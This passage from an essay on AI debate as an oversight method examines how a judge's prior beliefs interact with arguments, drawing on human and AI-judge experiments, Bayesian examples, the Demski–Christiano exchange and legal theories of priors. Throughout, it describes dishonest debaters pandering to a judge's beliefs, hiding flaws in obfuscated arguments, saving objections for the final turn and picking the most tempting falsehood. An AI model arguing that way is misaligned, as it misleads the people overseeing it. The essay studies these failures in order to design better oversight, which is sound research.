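Debaters who choose their own answers can pander to the slant directly, as the models tested by Carro and colleagues did when they switched to the judge's supposed side. Debaters with assigned answers can still pander through their choice of supporting claims. Suppose an honest debater has a strange-sounding argument with a likelihood ratio of 5 and a familiar one with a ratio of 2. If the judge divides the strange argument's ratio by 4 because it sounds implausible, the ratio falls to 1.25, and a debater who wants to win will use the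 familiar argument even though it is weaker evidence. Training would then teach even honest debaters to leave out their best evidence.

### Two copies of one model

Distrusting a source for its implausible claims makes sense if sources differ in reliability. One newspaper may have better reporters than another, so its accuracy on one story is evidence about its accuracy on the next. But two copies of one model have the same knowledge and abilities, and each is rewarded for winning. If the experimenter assigns the answers, an implausible answer is not evidence about the competence of the copy defending it.

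The debaters are copies that differ only in which one has the true answer, so the probability that a debater has the false answer is the probability that its answer is false. If a judge gives an answer a 20% probability, trusts its defender only 20% as a result, and then discounts the defender's arguments, the judge has used the same information twice. Bovens and Hartmann's formula doesn't show that this distrust is rational, because it treats the source's reliability and the truth of the claim as separate questions, and in this kind of debate they are the same question.

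The judge may still doubt whether the model knows the subject. That doubt applies to both copies equally, so it should pull every likelihood ratio closer to 1 and leave the judge nearer to the prior. It is not a reason to discount one side more than the other.

Supporting claims are a harder case. If a debater says something that the judge has independent reason to think false, the judge can fairly hold it against that debater's answer. But the judge has to ask whether the claim is surprising for a different reason than the answer is. A judge who believes that supersonic airliners never existed will be surprised by the answer that American policy restricted a market for them, and surprised again by a supporting quotation from an airline that flew them. Both surprises come from the same mistaken belief, so discounting the answer and then the quotation would count that belief twice.

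The judge also should not trust a debater more because its remarks sound familiar. In the formula, a plausible claim raises trust because unreliable sources are less likely to make it than reliable ones. But a debater that wants to win will make plausible claims whichever side it is on, so they do not help the judge tell a reliable debater from an unreliable one.

A false quotation is better evidence, but how much better depends on the model. If it misquotes in 30% of debates when defending a false answer and in 20% when defending a true one, catching it once has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. A judge who treated the model like a human witness caught lying would overreact. Developers could measure these two rates by running debates on questions with known answers.

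Copies also complicate the opposite situation, in which both debaters accept a premise that the judge finds implausible. The side that the premise hurts has no motive to concede it falsely, so the concession is some evidence that the premise is true. But the copies learned from the same data and are likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose the model judges such premises correctly nine times out of ten, whether they are true or false. Counting the copies' agreement as one judgment should raise a premise the judge considered 20% likely to 69%. Treating them as independent witnesses would raise it to 95%.

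## What experiments show about judges who start out wrong

A judge who keeps a false answer after hearing a good argument may be biased, or may be right to want more evidence. To tell bias from caution, an experimenter has to know the judge's odds before and after the debate and how strong the evidence was. Judges can report their odds, but it is much harder to establish how far the arguments should move a careful reader.

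Early experiments mostly avoided the problem by asking about a text that the judges could not see, which left them little reason to favour either answer. Elasky and colleagues recount that debate beat consultancy in several of these studies, including a 2024 experiment by Khan and colleagues with AI debaters. The advantage shrank when judges could read the text, which suggests that the debaters had helped mainly by finding the right passages. Kenton and colleagues found smaller gains in 2024 on mathematics, coding and logic, where nothing was hidden. Changing the mind of a judge who already favours one answer may be harder than supplying missing facts to a judge who favours neither.

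### Correcting people who hold a false belief

Carro and colleagues designed their 2026 experiments around judges with mistaken beliefs. They chose ten scientific and technical subjects that few people know well, such as nuclear fusion, exoplanets and 3D-printed organs. For each subject they wrote one true and one false background claim, for example that scientists have or have not achieved controlled fusion. They also wrote ten pairs of specific statements for the debaters to defend, in which one statement fit the true claim and the other fit the false one. People's specific answers matched their background beliefs about 67% of the time.

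The researchers recruited about 690 people online for five experiments and kept the responses of 507, with roughly equal numbers holding true and false background beliefs. Each judge took part in only one debate or consultancy, and the debaters did not know what the judge believed. In the main experiment, 92 judges chose a statement, read a debate about it and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Another 80 judges each questioned a single consultant, who defended the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

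The published percentages can be converted into numbers of judges.

| Format and background belief | Started wrong | Of these, corrected | Started right | Of these, misled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, true belief | 18 | 6 (33%) | 29 | 2 (7%) |
| Debate, false belief | 36 | 13 (36%) | 9 | 2 (22%) |
| Consultancy, true belief | 19 | 10 (53%) | 29 | 11 (38%) |
| Consultancy, false belief | 20 | 6 (30%) | 12 | 7 (58%) |

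Debate corrected mistaken judges no more often than consultancy did (19 of 54, or 35%, compared with 16 of 39, or 41%). But judges who started out right gave up the correct answer less often after a debate (4 of 38) than after a consultancy (18 of 41). An opponent seems to have helped mainly by protecting judges who were already right.

The counts also allow a rough test for biased reading. If judges with a false background belief discount arguments against it, they should be harder to correct than judges who hold the true belief but guessed wrong on the specific question. The two groups changed their minds at almost the same rate, 36% and 33%. A legitimately stronger prior would also have made the first group harder to correct, so the data show no sign of either effect. With only 54 judges, though, either effect could easily have gone undetected.

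The accuracy of judges with a false background belief improved from 20.0% to 44.4%, still worse than a coin toss, and this change was not statistically significant on its own. Judges with a true background belief also improved, from 61.7% to 70.2%. Their accuracy would have fallen to 50% if everyone had started guessing, so debate did more than make people unsure.

Part of the overall gain may be due to an unlucky start. Across all the human experiments, judges averaged 48.5% before hearing any arguments, so a group that starts at 41.3% by chance is likely to score somewhat higher when asked again. The final accuracies for debate and consultancy, 57.6% and 48.8%, are also close enough that chance could explain the difference in groups of this size.

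Carro and colleagues tested whether correcting judges on one question would also improve their answers to related questions. After a debate about American policy on supersonic aircraft, for example, they asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Someone who had learned from the debate that supersonic airliners existed should find the commercial flight more plausible. The 89 judges in this experiment started at 50.6% accuracy and finished at 58.4%. Their final accuracy was almost the same as that of judges who answered the debated question, but it was not significantly better than chance. The result is consistent with debate changing people's background beliefs, but doesn't establish that it does.

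### Beliefs that people care about

People may defend a belief about vaccines more stubbornly than one about exoplanets. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used 34 Americans with mainstream views on COVID-19 as judges, along with 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. The judges assessed claims about, for example, whether homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. GPT-4o supplied the arguments, drawing on both reliable sources and misinformation, and the judges could ask questions over three rounds. Each format produced 448 sessions.

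| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy | Debate's final lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points |

Debate's advantage over consultancy was much larger for mainstream judges than for sceptics, for whom it was not statistically significant. The difference arose because consultancy made mainstream judges worse, while both groups improved by about seven points during debates. When a consultant argued against a correct answer, only 39.5% of mainstream judges kept it, compared with 60.9% of sceptics.

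Before any debate, the sceptics were already right about 62% of the claims, almost as often as the mainstream judges. Doubting vaccines in general apparently did little to make people wrong about the particular claims in the study. The experiment shows that debate can help people with unconventional views, but it provides less evidence about judges whose priors point to the false answer.

The comparison between debate and consultancy was not randomised. All 68 participants judged consultancies first, and Rahman and colleagues then picked 51 of them to judge debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Some of debate's advantage may come from better and more practised judges.

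Mistaken judges who were more confident before a debate were less likely to change their minds after it. Of those whose initial confidence was below 40%, 61.5% switched to the correct answer, compared with 50% of moderately confident judges and 33.3% of those above 70%. This decline could reflect stubbornness, but it could also reflect correct use of Bayes' rule, because a more confident judge needs stronger evidence to change sides. Distinguishing the two would require knowing how strong the evidence was.

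In the experiments on unfamiliar science, judges who were less confident at the start gained about four points more than the others, but this difference was not significant. The judges rated their confidence on a scale from "not at all" to "extremely", so a rating of 60 does not mean a 60% probability and cannot serve as the prior in Bayes' rule.

Confidence after a debate was more informative. In Carro and colleagues' pooled data, 61% of judges who had read debates were right, rising to 75% among the 28% who rated their confidence at 85 or higher. Rahman and colleagues measured confidence with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, where they heard only one side, so after consultancies they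 would have scored better by always answering 50%. They were overconfident after debates too, but less so.

### When trusting the AI is reasonable

A judge may also begin with a belief about the AI itself. If a model is usually right, its answer is evidence, and a judge who gives it weight is not being biased. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) told 106 freelancers that a GPT-4 model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time." The model was right on 75% of the 48 questions, which covered surgery, contract law, evidence law and translation into Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants gave a probability for each of two answers, read the model's answer and revised their estimates. They then researched the question online for about twenty minutes and revised their estimates again. Half also received a list of research questions the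 model had written to help them check its answer.

Accepting the model's answer every time would have given 75% accuracy. Participants reached 74% after their research, or 73% if they had the list. *Confirmation bias*, the extended version that Recchia, Mangat and colleagues released in 2025, describes ten other people who did the same research without seeing any AI answer. They averaged 73%, and the best two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 who had seen the model's answers. Ten people are too few to show that seeing the answers lowered the others' accuracy.

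Even when the model's answer was wrong, participants became more confident in it after researching it, although their confidence rose more when the answer was right. Several said they had found nothing that contradicted the model. Recchia and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour information that supports what one already believes.

But some of that extra confidence could be justified. Suppose a participant is 75% sure of the model's answer, and that research would expose a wrong answer half the time and never cast doubt on a right one. Finding no evidence against the answer has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.5 = 2 in the model's favour, so confidence should rise to 86%. If research would expose only one wrong answer in ten, the ratio is 1/0.9 = 1.11, and confidence should rise only to 77%. In both cases, confidence should rise even on questions where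 the model is wrong, because the participant cannot tell them apart from the others.

The experiment did not measure how likely each participant was to find an error, so we cannot tell how much of the increase was excessive. But that chance may have been low, because experts thought that only 39% of the model's research questions for the twelve problems it got wrong would steer a non-expert towards the right answer. Failing to find an error with the help of such questions is weak evidence that the model was right.

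Deference can even look like good supervision. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues reported that people chatting with a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model could alone. Recchia and colleagues re-examined the transcripts and found that, on factual questions, people who got the answer right had exchanged fewer messages with the model, and those who sent none did best. The participants may have been answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. This works as long as people know things the model does not, so it becomes less useful as models learn more. People who do this also never catch the model's errors on questions they cannot answer themselves.

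In a preliminary experiment, showing people arguments for both answers reduced their reliance on the model. The 192 participants each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5, which had answered 75% of the questions correctly when asked directly. Half first read an AI-written argument for each of the two answers. These participants typically multiplied their odds on the model's answer by 2.9, compared with 5.0 for the others.

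For someone who knows only that a source is right 75% of the time on two-option questions, the source's answer has a likelihood ratio of 0.75/0.25 = 3. By that standard, participants who had seen both arguments gave the model about the right weight, while the others gave it too much. The standard is approximate because nobody had told the participants the exact figure and their conversations gave them other evidence.

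In an analysis that Recchia and colleagues had not planned in advance, when the model was wrong, people who had read both arguments were more accurate than people who had not. Across all questions, those who had read the arguments were 73% accurate and the others 69%, but the planned tests found no benefit from the arguments, and neither group beat the model's own 75%. Those who had read the arguments also had slightly worse Brier scores, at 0.376 against 0.329. The researchers' explanation is that people who had not read the arguments trusted the model more, and the model was usually right. Reducing trust in a reliable source helps on the questions it gets wrong but can reduce accuracy on the rest.

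### Beliefs given to AI judges by prompt

Researchers who want to study an AI judge with a false belief usually have to give it one. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the true statement about 85% of the time before reading any debate, which left few mistakes to study. The researchers therefore wrote either the true or the false background claim into the judge's instructions. The table gives the judges' accuracy before and after they read a debate.

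| AI judge | Given the false belief | Given the true belief |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.1% → 8.1% | 91.4% → 93.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.7% → 5.6% | 86.4% → 99.5% |
| GPT-4o | 17.7% → 26.8% | 89.9% → 94.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.1% → 7.6% | 99.0% → 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.5% → 20.2% | 97.0% → 100% |

Debate seems to have pushed Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 further towards whichever belief they had been given, although the changes for Claude were small and could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro started with the lowest accuracy under the false belief and improved the most, but it was still wrong in about four out of five cases. A judge that counted its prior again with every argument would behave like GPT-5.2.

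A judge that was only following its instructions would produce the same pattern. The instructions told each judge to answer authentically from an assigned perspective, but also to revise that perspective if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that these instructions may seem contradictory to a model, and that the results may partly reflect how it resolves the conflict. Debate could also make the role easier to play. Each debater had to argue consistently from one of the two background claims, so the transcript made it clearer which statement a judge with the assigned belief should choose. This may be why GPT-5.2 became less accurate.

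Claude's results in consultancy, where the judge hears only one adviser, suggest that it did not hold its assigned belief firmly. It moved towards the adviser both when that belief was false, where its accuracy rose from 11% to 21%, and when it was true, where its accuracy fell from 92% to 75%. A person with a settled false belief might do this too, but an adviser gives less new information to a model that can already answer most of the questions.

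Besides giving instructions, the researchers tried to change the beliefs of three small open models by adjusting their internal activity during processing to resemble that of a persona likely to hold the intended belief, such as someone afraid of flying. On its own, this method produced the intended false answer only 34% of the time in a Llama model and 37% in a Qwen model, compared with 55% to 80% for methods that included a written belief.

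With such weak judges, the order of the arguments could matter more than their content. Gemma judges that had been given the true belief were right 72% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first, and 20% when it came second. In an experiment that used only one order, this could easily have looked like an effect of belief. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no significant order effect.

Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o judges the age, education, politics and COVID-19 beliefs of their human participants. These judges reached 78.5% accuracy after debates, compared with 70.1% for the humans and 69.8% for GPT-4o without a persona. But they agreed with their human counterparts after debates only 66% of the time, compared with 68% for GPT-4o without a persona. The personas may have improved accuracy without reproducing the participants' priors.

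To check whether the findings extended beyond COVID-19, the researchers added 184 claims about climate change and used only AI judges for them. About four fifths of these claims were true, so a judge who called every claim true would have scored about 80%. Accuracy on such a set is therefore a poor guide to whether a judge has overcome a false belief.

### Judges that check and judges that take the critic's word

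A judge can lean towards one verdict without being assigned a belief. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, one model wrote a program or solved a visual puzzle, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Some judges accepted too many solutions when they saw no arguments, while Claude Opus 4.5 rejected too many.

The researchers wanted a measure that would not reward a judge for such a leaning, and chose macro-F1. It starts from a score for each verdict, which for the verdict "wrong" is

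F1 = 2 × wrong answers caught / (2 × wrong answers caught + right answers rejected + wrong answers missed)

The score for "correct" works the same way, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. Suppose 80 of 100 solutions are correct. One judge accepts everything, and another recognises 70% of the correct solutions and 70% of the wrong ones.

| Judge | Accuracy | F1 for "correct" | F1 for "wrong" | Macro-F1 |
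|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80% | 0.89 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Recognises 70% of each kind | 70% | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.64 |

The second judge scores higher on macro-F1 because it can tell right solutions from wrong ones to some extent. The first judge scores lower because it follows its prior, even though doing so gives higher accuracy on these solutions. A gain in macro-F1 is therefore good evidence that a judge has become better at telling right solutions from wrong ones, but not that it has given its prior the proper weight.

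Adding a critic helped in three of the five pairings that Elasky and colleagues tested. They also reviewed the judges' written reasoning to see how often judges reached a correct verdict by doing their own checking.

| Debater and judge | Change in macro-F1 from consultancy to debate | Judge checked for itself, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B, code | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
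| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, puzzles | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5, puzzles | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B, code | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B, code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

The critic had the previously described advantage over the judge only in the three successful pairings, where the judge also checked the critic's objection. In the other two, the judge checked less once a critic had spoken, often just summarising what it had heard. Because both conditions failed together, the experiment cannot show whether either one alone would have been enough. The size of the benefit also depended on the instructions, with the first pairing gaining 7.3 points under a simpler prompt instead of 14.0.

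In the first pairing, adding a second consultant instead of a critic made no significant difference, so the extra text alone does not explain the benefit.

These results are relevant to priors because the judges leaned in different directions. The Qwen and Gemini judges improved mostly by rejecting more wrong solutions, while Opus 4.5 improved mostly by accepting more right ones. A critic that only made judges more suspicious would have made Opus 4.5 worse. Debate can therefore correct a general leaning in either direction, at least when the judge can check the objection. The experiment did not involve mistaken beliefs about particular questions, and code and puzzles are easier to check than most disputed claims.

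### Voting and discussion

Several judges might correct one another's mistakes. Carro and colleagues tested this first by taking people who had read the same debate but never met, sorting them into 72 groups of three after the data was collected, and counting their votes. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. When votes were weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result in any of the human experiments.

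When most members of a group held a false background belief, the majority vote was right after only 41.7% of debates, or 44.4% when the vote took confidence into account. This is expected, because voting strengthens whatever tendency the members share. If three independent judges are each right 44% of the time, their majority is right 41% of the time. The theoretical case for juries depends on the members not all making the same mistake.

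Discussion made people more confident but not more accurate. In one experiment, groups of two to four people read a debate and then talked for three to ten minutes. Their average confidence rose from 66 to 71, but their accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%. Among people who instead exchanged messages with two AI judges, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which was not a significant improvement.

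Judges on AI panels can go along with the majority instead of judging for themselves. Carro and colleagues formed panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, assigning one belief to two copies and the other belief to the third. During discussion, 25% of the judges who were in the minority after the debate changed their answer, compared with 8% of those in the majority. When the researchers required the copies to agree, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Lone judges with the right answer gave it up somewhat more often than those with the wrong one, but the difference was not significant.

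Discussion raised the accuracy of panels of seven different judges from 58.3% to 64.3%, but lowered that of panels of seven copies of Claude from 50.9% to 48.1%. The diverse panels used different models and also gave each judge a different persona, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. Increasing a panel from three judges to seven did not significantly change its final accuracy.

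These results do not show whether a group gives its prior the right weight. The experimenters assigned each belief to nearly equal numbers of AI judges, so a discussion mainly tested which role gave way to the other. A false belief shared by the human judges could have been reasonable given what they knew, or it could have distorted how they read the debate, and their votes would look the same in either case.

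### Falsehoods that nobody chose to suit the judge

Carro and colleagues wrote false answers to be plausible and to match the true ones in length and detail. Rahman and colleagues took claims from a fact-checking collection and kept those with believable wrong answers. Elasky and colleagues used wrong solutions that a model had produced by mistake. No debater in these experiments searched through many falsehoods for the one that a particular judge would find most tempting.

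The results therefore describe average cases. In the earlier illustration, a judge's accuracy fell from 76% to 32% when the debater could pick the most plausible of ten falsehoods. The rise from 41.3% to 57.6% is weak evidence of how the same people would do against an opponent who could pick falsehoods that way.

Rahman and colleagues came a little closer to testing a debater who adapts to the judge. In some debates, they told the debaters about the AI judge's persona and beliefs. The judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters had this information and 77.3% when they did not, so it gave the dishonest debater no visible advantage. But the honest debater had the same information, and the dishonest one still had to defend its assigned answer.

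## What the judge can be told to do with the prior

A debate judge can be told to vote for whichever answer seems more likely once the debate is over. A calibrated judge who applies Bayes' rule will get the most verdicts right this way. But the verdicts also train the debaters, and this instruction can reward bad arguments even when the verdicts are correct.

### Voting for the likelier answer

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, raised this problem in a 2020 online exchange with Paul Christiano. In his example, a judge who can add only two numbers at a time wants the total of a long list. The debaters are supposed to learn to split the list, as in the earlier example of counting primes. One debater states the total and the sum of each half, and they keep splitting whichever half the opponent disputes until they reach a pair the judge can add.

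A judge who votes for the likelier answer gives the debaters little reason to learn to split the list correctly. Both debaters make many mistakes early in training, so a claim about half the list is weak evidence, and so is a denial of it. Neither changes the judge's opinion much, so a debater who splits the list correctly earns no more reward than one who only states a total.

The problem remains even when the debaters are good. If one debater answers first, it can take the best answer, and the judge learns to expect the second debater to be wrong. Demski imagines a first debater who says that a list of numbers adds up to 92. The second says 91 and gives the sums of the two halves as 50 and 41. The first calls this a lie without giving any sums of its own, and wins because the judge trusts it. A judge who trusts neither debater is no better off, because checking a few pairs isn't enough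 to establish the total.

Here the judge's prior is about the speakers, but a prior about the answers can also make evidence useless to a debater. Richard Posner, an American judge known for applying economics to law, described how this could happen in court. Suppose a judge has seen many similar cases and starts with odds of 100 to 1 that the defendant is guilty. Evidence that favours innocence by 8 to 1 still leaves the odds at 12.5 to 1 for guilt. Ignoring such evidence is rational in each case, but once lawyers notice, they have less reason to gather any. The judge's starting odds came from trials in which both sides had brought plenty of evidence, so those odds become less accurate as lawyers bring less.

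### Rules that punish bad arguments

Demski considered two stricter rules. One comes from high school debating, where a claim stands unless the opponent refutes it, and a refutation stands unless someone refutes it. The judge's beliefs matter less under this rule, but nobody can answer the last speaker, so a dishonest debater would learn to save an objection for the final turn.

Under the other rule, the first debater to say something the judge recognises as false loses, and the opponent may help the judge recognise it. If nobody is caught, the judge votes for the more likely answer. The rule seems to encourage honesty, but it also makes every extra statement another chance to lose. The debater who said 92 does best to add nothing, and the one who offered 50 and 41 took a risk for no benefit. The judge's prior can also decide the verdict in a new way, because a judge who believes that supersonic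 airliners never existed may mistake a true statement about them for the first falsehood.

Christiano replied that the weight of an unchallenged claim should depend on how much time is left. If no time remains, the judge makes a best guess. If *N* + 1 rounds remain and nobody objects, the judge assumes that each debater could have defended every statement in a debate of *N* rounds. When the debaters disagree about a claim, they hold a shorter debate about that claim alone.

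For a list of 1,024 numbers, it takes nine splits to trace a false total to a pair with a false sum. If there is time for all nine and a competent opponent doesn't object, the total is probably right. If there is time for only five, the dispute would end with 32 numbers that the judge cannot add, so the opponent's silence is much weaker evidence that the total is right. Debaters no longer gain by staying vague, because one who supports its answer beats one who neither supports its own answer nor challenges the other.

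Under this rule, the judge still uses the prior, but more on the small claims at the end of the debate than on the answer itself. Christiano expected judges in very short debates to fall back on their priors and report low confidence when they did. Using the prior on small claims is an improvement if judges have fewer misconceptions about them than about the original question. Trained debaters may still steer the debate toward small claims that people get wrong.

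Christiano acknowledged that the assumption fails early in training, when debaters miss errors they could have challenged. Even later, silence shows only that neither debater expects to gain much by objecting. An opponent facing an obfuscated argument might also stay silent because it cannot find the flaw. Christiano thought it was still an open research question how much a judge can infer when two rival answers both go unchallenged. Meanwhile, the OpenAI team told its judges to assume that both answers were reasonable.

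### Scoring the change in belief

A judge could also state the odds before and after the debate and give the win to whichever side gained. Suppose the judge's belief in the plausible answer falls from 90% to 75%. The odds fall from 9:1 to 3:1, so the evidence favours the less plausible answer by 3 to 1. The judge would give the win to that answer, despite still believing that the plausible one is more likely to be correct.

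Whether the judge should use the prior or ignore it depends on how often answers that seem this plausible turn out to be true. Suppose the judge always starts out 90% sure of one answer, and the evidence points to the true answer three times out of four. A judge who uses the prior always picks the plausible answer, because this evidence is too weak to overturn odds of 9:1, while a judge who ignores the prior always follows the evidence.

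| How often the plausible answer is true | Correct when voting for the likelier answer | Correct when scoring the change | Chance the plausible answer is true after a fall from 90% to 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 75% | 75% |
| 75% | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 25% |
| 30% | 30% | 75% | 12.5% |

In the first row, the prior is calibrated, so scoring the change discards useful information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) calls this mistake the base rate fallacy and illustrates it with blood found at a crime scene. The defendant's blood matches, but so would the blood of 5% of unrelated people. If the defendant had a 1% chance of being the source before the test, the match raises that chance to only about 17%. A judge who scored the change would still name the defendant, because a match is twenty times as likely if the defendant is the source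 as it is if an unrelated person is.

In the third row, the prior carries no information, and scoring the change is clearly better. Its accuracy also stays at 75% in every row, however plausible the falsehoods are, so a dishonest debater gains nothing by searching for one the judge will readily believe.

All this assumes that the judge weighs the evidence correctly. Guess and Coppock found that people on both sides of the death penalty debate moved toward the evidence they read, which gives some reason for optimism about the direction of the change. But scoring the change only removes the prior from the starting odds, where using it is legitimate. The judge can still wrongly discount each argument because its conclusion seems unlikely, and so move the wrong way. In the earlier example of double counting, two good arguments lowered such a judge's belief in the true answer from 20% to 12%,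 so scoring the change would give the win to the dishonest debater.

The table below applies all five rules to one debate. The judge's belief in the plausible answer falls from 90% to 75%. The debater defending that answer is caught making a false statement about a side issue, but also makes the final objection, which the opponent has no time to answer.

| Instruction to the judge | Winning answer | What debaters learn to do |
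|---|---|---|
| Vote for the likelier answer | Plausible | Defend what the judge already believes |
| Let unrefuted claims stand | Plausible | Save an objection for the last turn |
| First detected falsehood loses | Less plausible | Say as little as possible |
| Trust unchallenged claims according to the time left | Plausible | Make claims that would survive a challenge |
| Score the change in belief | Less plausible | Find evidence that moves the judge |

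### When subtracting the prior changes what debaters do

If the experimenter assigns the answers, subtracting the prior may make no difference to how the debaters argue. Suppose a debater's reward is the judge's final log-odds on its answer:

reward = prior log-odds + log of the likelihood ratio

Subtracting the prior log-odds leaves only the second term. The debater cannot change the prior, so the subtraction shifts its reward by the same amount whatever it says, and the argument with the highest reward stays the same. The subtraction can make training less noisy, but on average it doesn't change the direction in which training pushes the debater.

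The choice of scale matters more than subtracting the starting probability. If the reward is measured as a probability, an argument with a likelihood ratio of 3 adds 15 percentage points for a debater who starts at 10%, 25 for one who starts at 50% and about 6 for one who starts at 90%. The prior therefore still affects the reward for each argument after the subtraction. On the log-odds scale, the argument adds the same amount from every starting point.

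A reward for winning can have a much larger effect. Suppose an honest debater has to defend an answer that the judge initially gives a 10% probability. The debater can make a solid argument with a likelihood ratio of 3, or gamble on one that has a one-in-five chance of a ratio of 12 and otherwise backfires, with a ratio of ½.

| Reward | Solid argument | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Win if the final belief is above 50% | Never wins | Wins 20% of the time |
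| Win if belief has risen | Always wins | Wins 20% of the time |
| Final log-odds (base 2), average | −1.58 | −3.25 |
| Change in log-odds (base 2), average | +1.58 | −0.08 |

Only the first reward favours the gamble. A judge that votes for the likelier answer can therefore teach a debater defending a counterintuitive truth to abandon solid evidence for a gamble that will probably fail.

When debaters choose their own answers, they also choose the starting odds, and subtracting those odds creates a new problem. Suppose ticket 79 wins a lottery with 1,000 tickets. One debater says the draw was fair, and the other says someone rigged it for ticket 79 to win. Ticket 79 was certain to win if the draw was rigged this way and had a 1 in 1,000 chance if it was fair, so the evidence favours rigging by 1,000 to 1. If the odds against this plot were a million to one before the draw, they are still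 a thousand to one after it. A judge who scores only the change in the odds would still declare the draw rigged.

A debater could invent an answer like this for almost any evidence by making it predict exactly what the evidence shows. The more general claim that someone rigged the draw for some ticket is no more likely after the result, because it has to spread its probability over all 1,000 tickets. Naming ticket 79 raises the likelihood ratio but lowers the prior, and scoring the change in the judge's belief ignores the prior. Voting for the likelier answer rewards debaters for pandering to the judge's beliefs, but it protects the judge from absurd answers that fit the evidence perfectly.

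### Even odds and the presumption of innocence

Lawyers have argued about the same choice for decades. Posner proposed that an unbiased juror or judge should start a trial with 1 to 1 odds that the plaintiff or prosecutor has a good case. The final odds then equal the likelihood ratio, so Posner's juror reaches the same verdicts as a judge who scores the change in belief.

Friedman, in *A presumption of innocence, not of even odds*, accepts that Bayes' rule is useful for thinking about trials but rejects even odds as the starting point. Stating a proposition does not make it as likely to be true as false. For example, nobody should give even odds to the claim that it literally rained cats and dogs yesterday. Treating the alternatives as equally likely also gives different odds depending on how someone divides them. Suppose an urn contains red, powder blue and royal blue balls in unknown numbers.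 The odds on drawing a red ball are 1:1 if the alternatives are red and blue, but 1:2 if the two blues count separately. In a debate, this would let whoever frames the answers influence the starting odds.

Friedman also objects that even odds conflict with the presumption of innocence, since a defendant presumed innocent should not start with a 50% chance of guilt. The Supreme Court of Connecticut had gone further in *State v. Skipper*, a case involving paternity evidence. According to *On Rational Jurisprudence* (2022), the court ruled that Bayes' theorem itself is inconsistent with the presumption because it requires a prior probability of guilt.

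*On Rational Jurisprudence* suggests that this dispute may have less substance than it seems. It proves that if a juror would acquit after hearing no testimony and convict after hearing some possible set of testimony, their verdicts can always be represented as those of the Bayesian juror Posner describes. Verdicts alone therefore reveal little about a juror's starting odds. For the same reason, a developer who told a debate judge to begin at even odds would need to ask for probabilities as well as verdicts to check whether the judge had obeyed.

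In *A Likelihood Story*, Sullivan (2019) argues that legal fact-finding should leave out priors. Sullivan imagines two cups, one with five white marbles and one red, the other with five red and one white. Someone picks a cup and draws a white marble. Even without knowing how the cup was chosen, most people guess that it was the mostly white one, because that cup was more likely to produce a white marble. Sullivan thinks courts should reason the same way, requiring a likelihood ratio above 1 for the ordinary civil standard and at least 10 for proof beyond reasonable doubt.

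One of Sullivan's reasons is that priors let prejudice in. If a juror believes that women drive badly, a woman accused of negligent driving can lose on weaker evidence than a man. This worry applies to debate, where a judge's prior may rest on a misconception. Sullivan's other reason is that the law should hold people responsible for what they did, not for what people like them tend to do, even if the statistics are accurate. This reason has no obvious counterpart in a debate about whether scientists have achieved controlled fusion. If the person with the cups is known to pick the mostly red one nine times out of ten, there is still a 64% chance that a white marble came from that cup, and ignoring the prior would be a mistake.

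*Reasonable Doubt and Reasonable Priors* takes the middle position that a juror should acquit if any reasonable starting point, even one the juror does not share, would leave enough doubt. Suppose a debate judge considers any starting odds from 1:1 to 9:1 in favour of the plausible answer reasonable. Evidence that favours the rival answer by 3 to 1 leaves the verdict open, because the final odds could favour either answer by 3 to 1. Evidence of 20 to 1 settles it for the rival from every starting point. A debate has no defendant to acquit, so when the verdict is open, a judge who followed this rule would have to ask for more evidence or decline to give a verdict.

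### Different verdicts for different purposes

Kaplow (2013), in *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules*, shows that the right treatment of the prior depends on what a ruling is for. Some rulings control what happens next, such as whether a nuclear power plant may operate. The authority should forbid the activity if

likelihood ratio > P(harmless) / P(harmful) × loss / gain

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly the evidence indicates harm. The loss comes from forbidding a harmless activity, and the gain comes from forbidding a harmful one. The prior belongs in this formula alongside the stakes, so even a small probability of disaster can justify refusing a licence.

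Other rulings matter mainly because people anticipate them. A court that holds careless drivers liable cannot undo the accident, but it can make other drivers more careful. In that case the court should impose liability if

likelihood ratio > (harmless acts discouraged × loss) / (harmful acts discouraged × gain)

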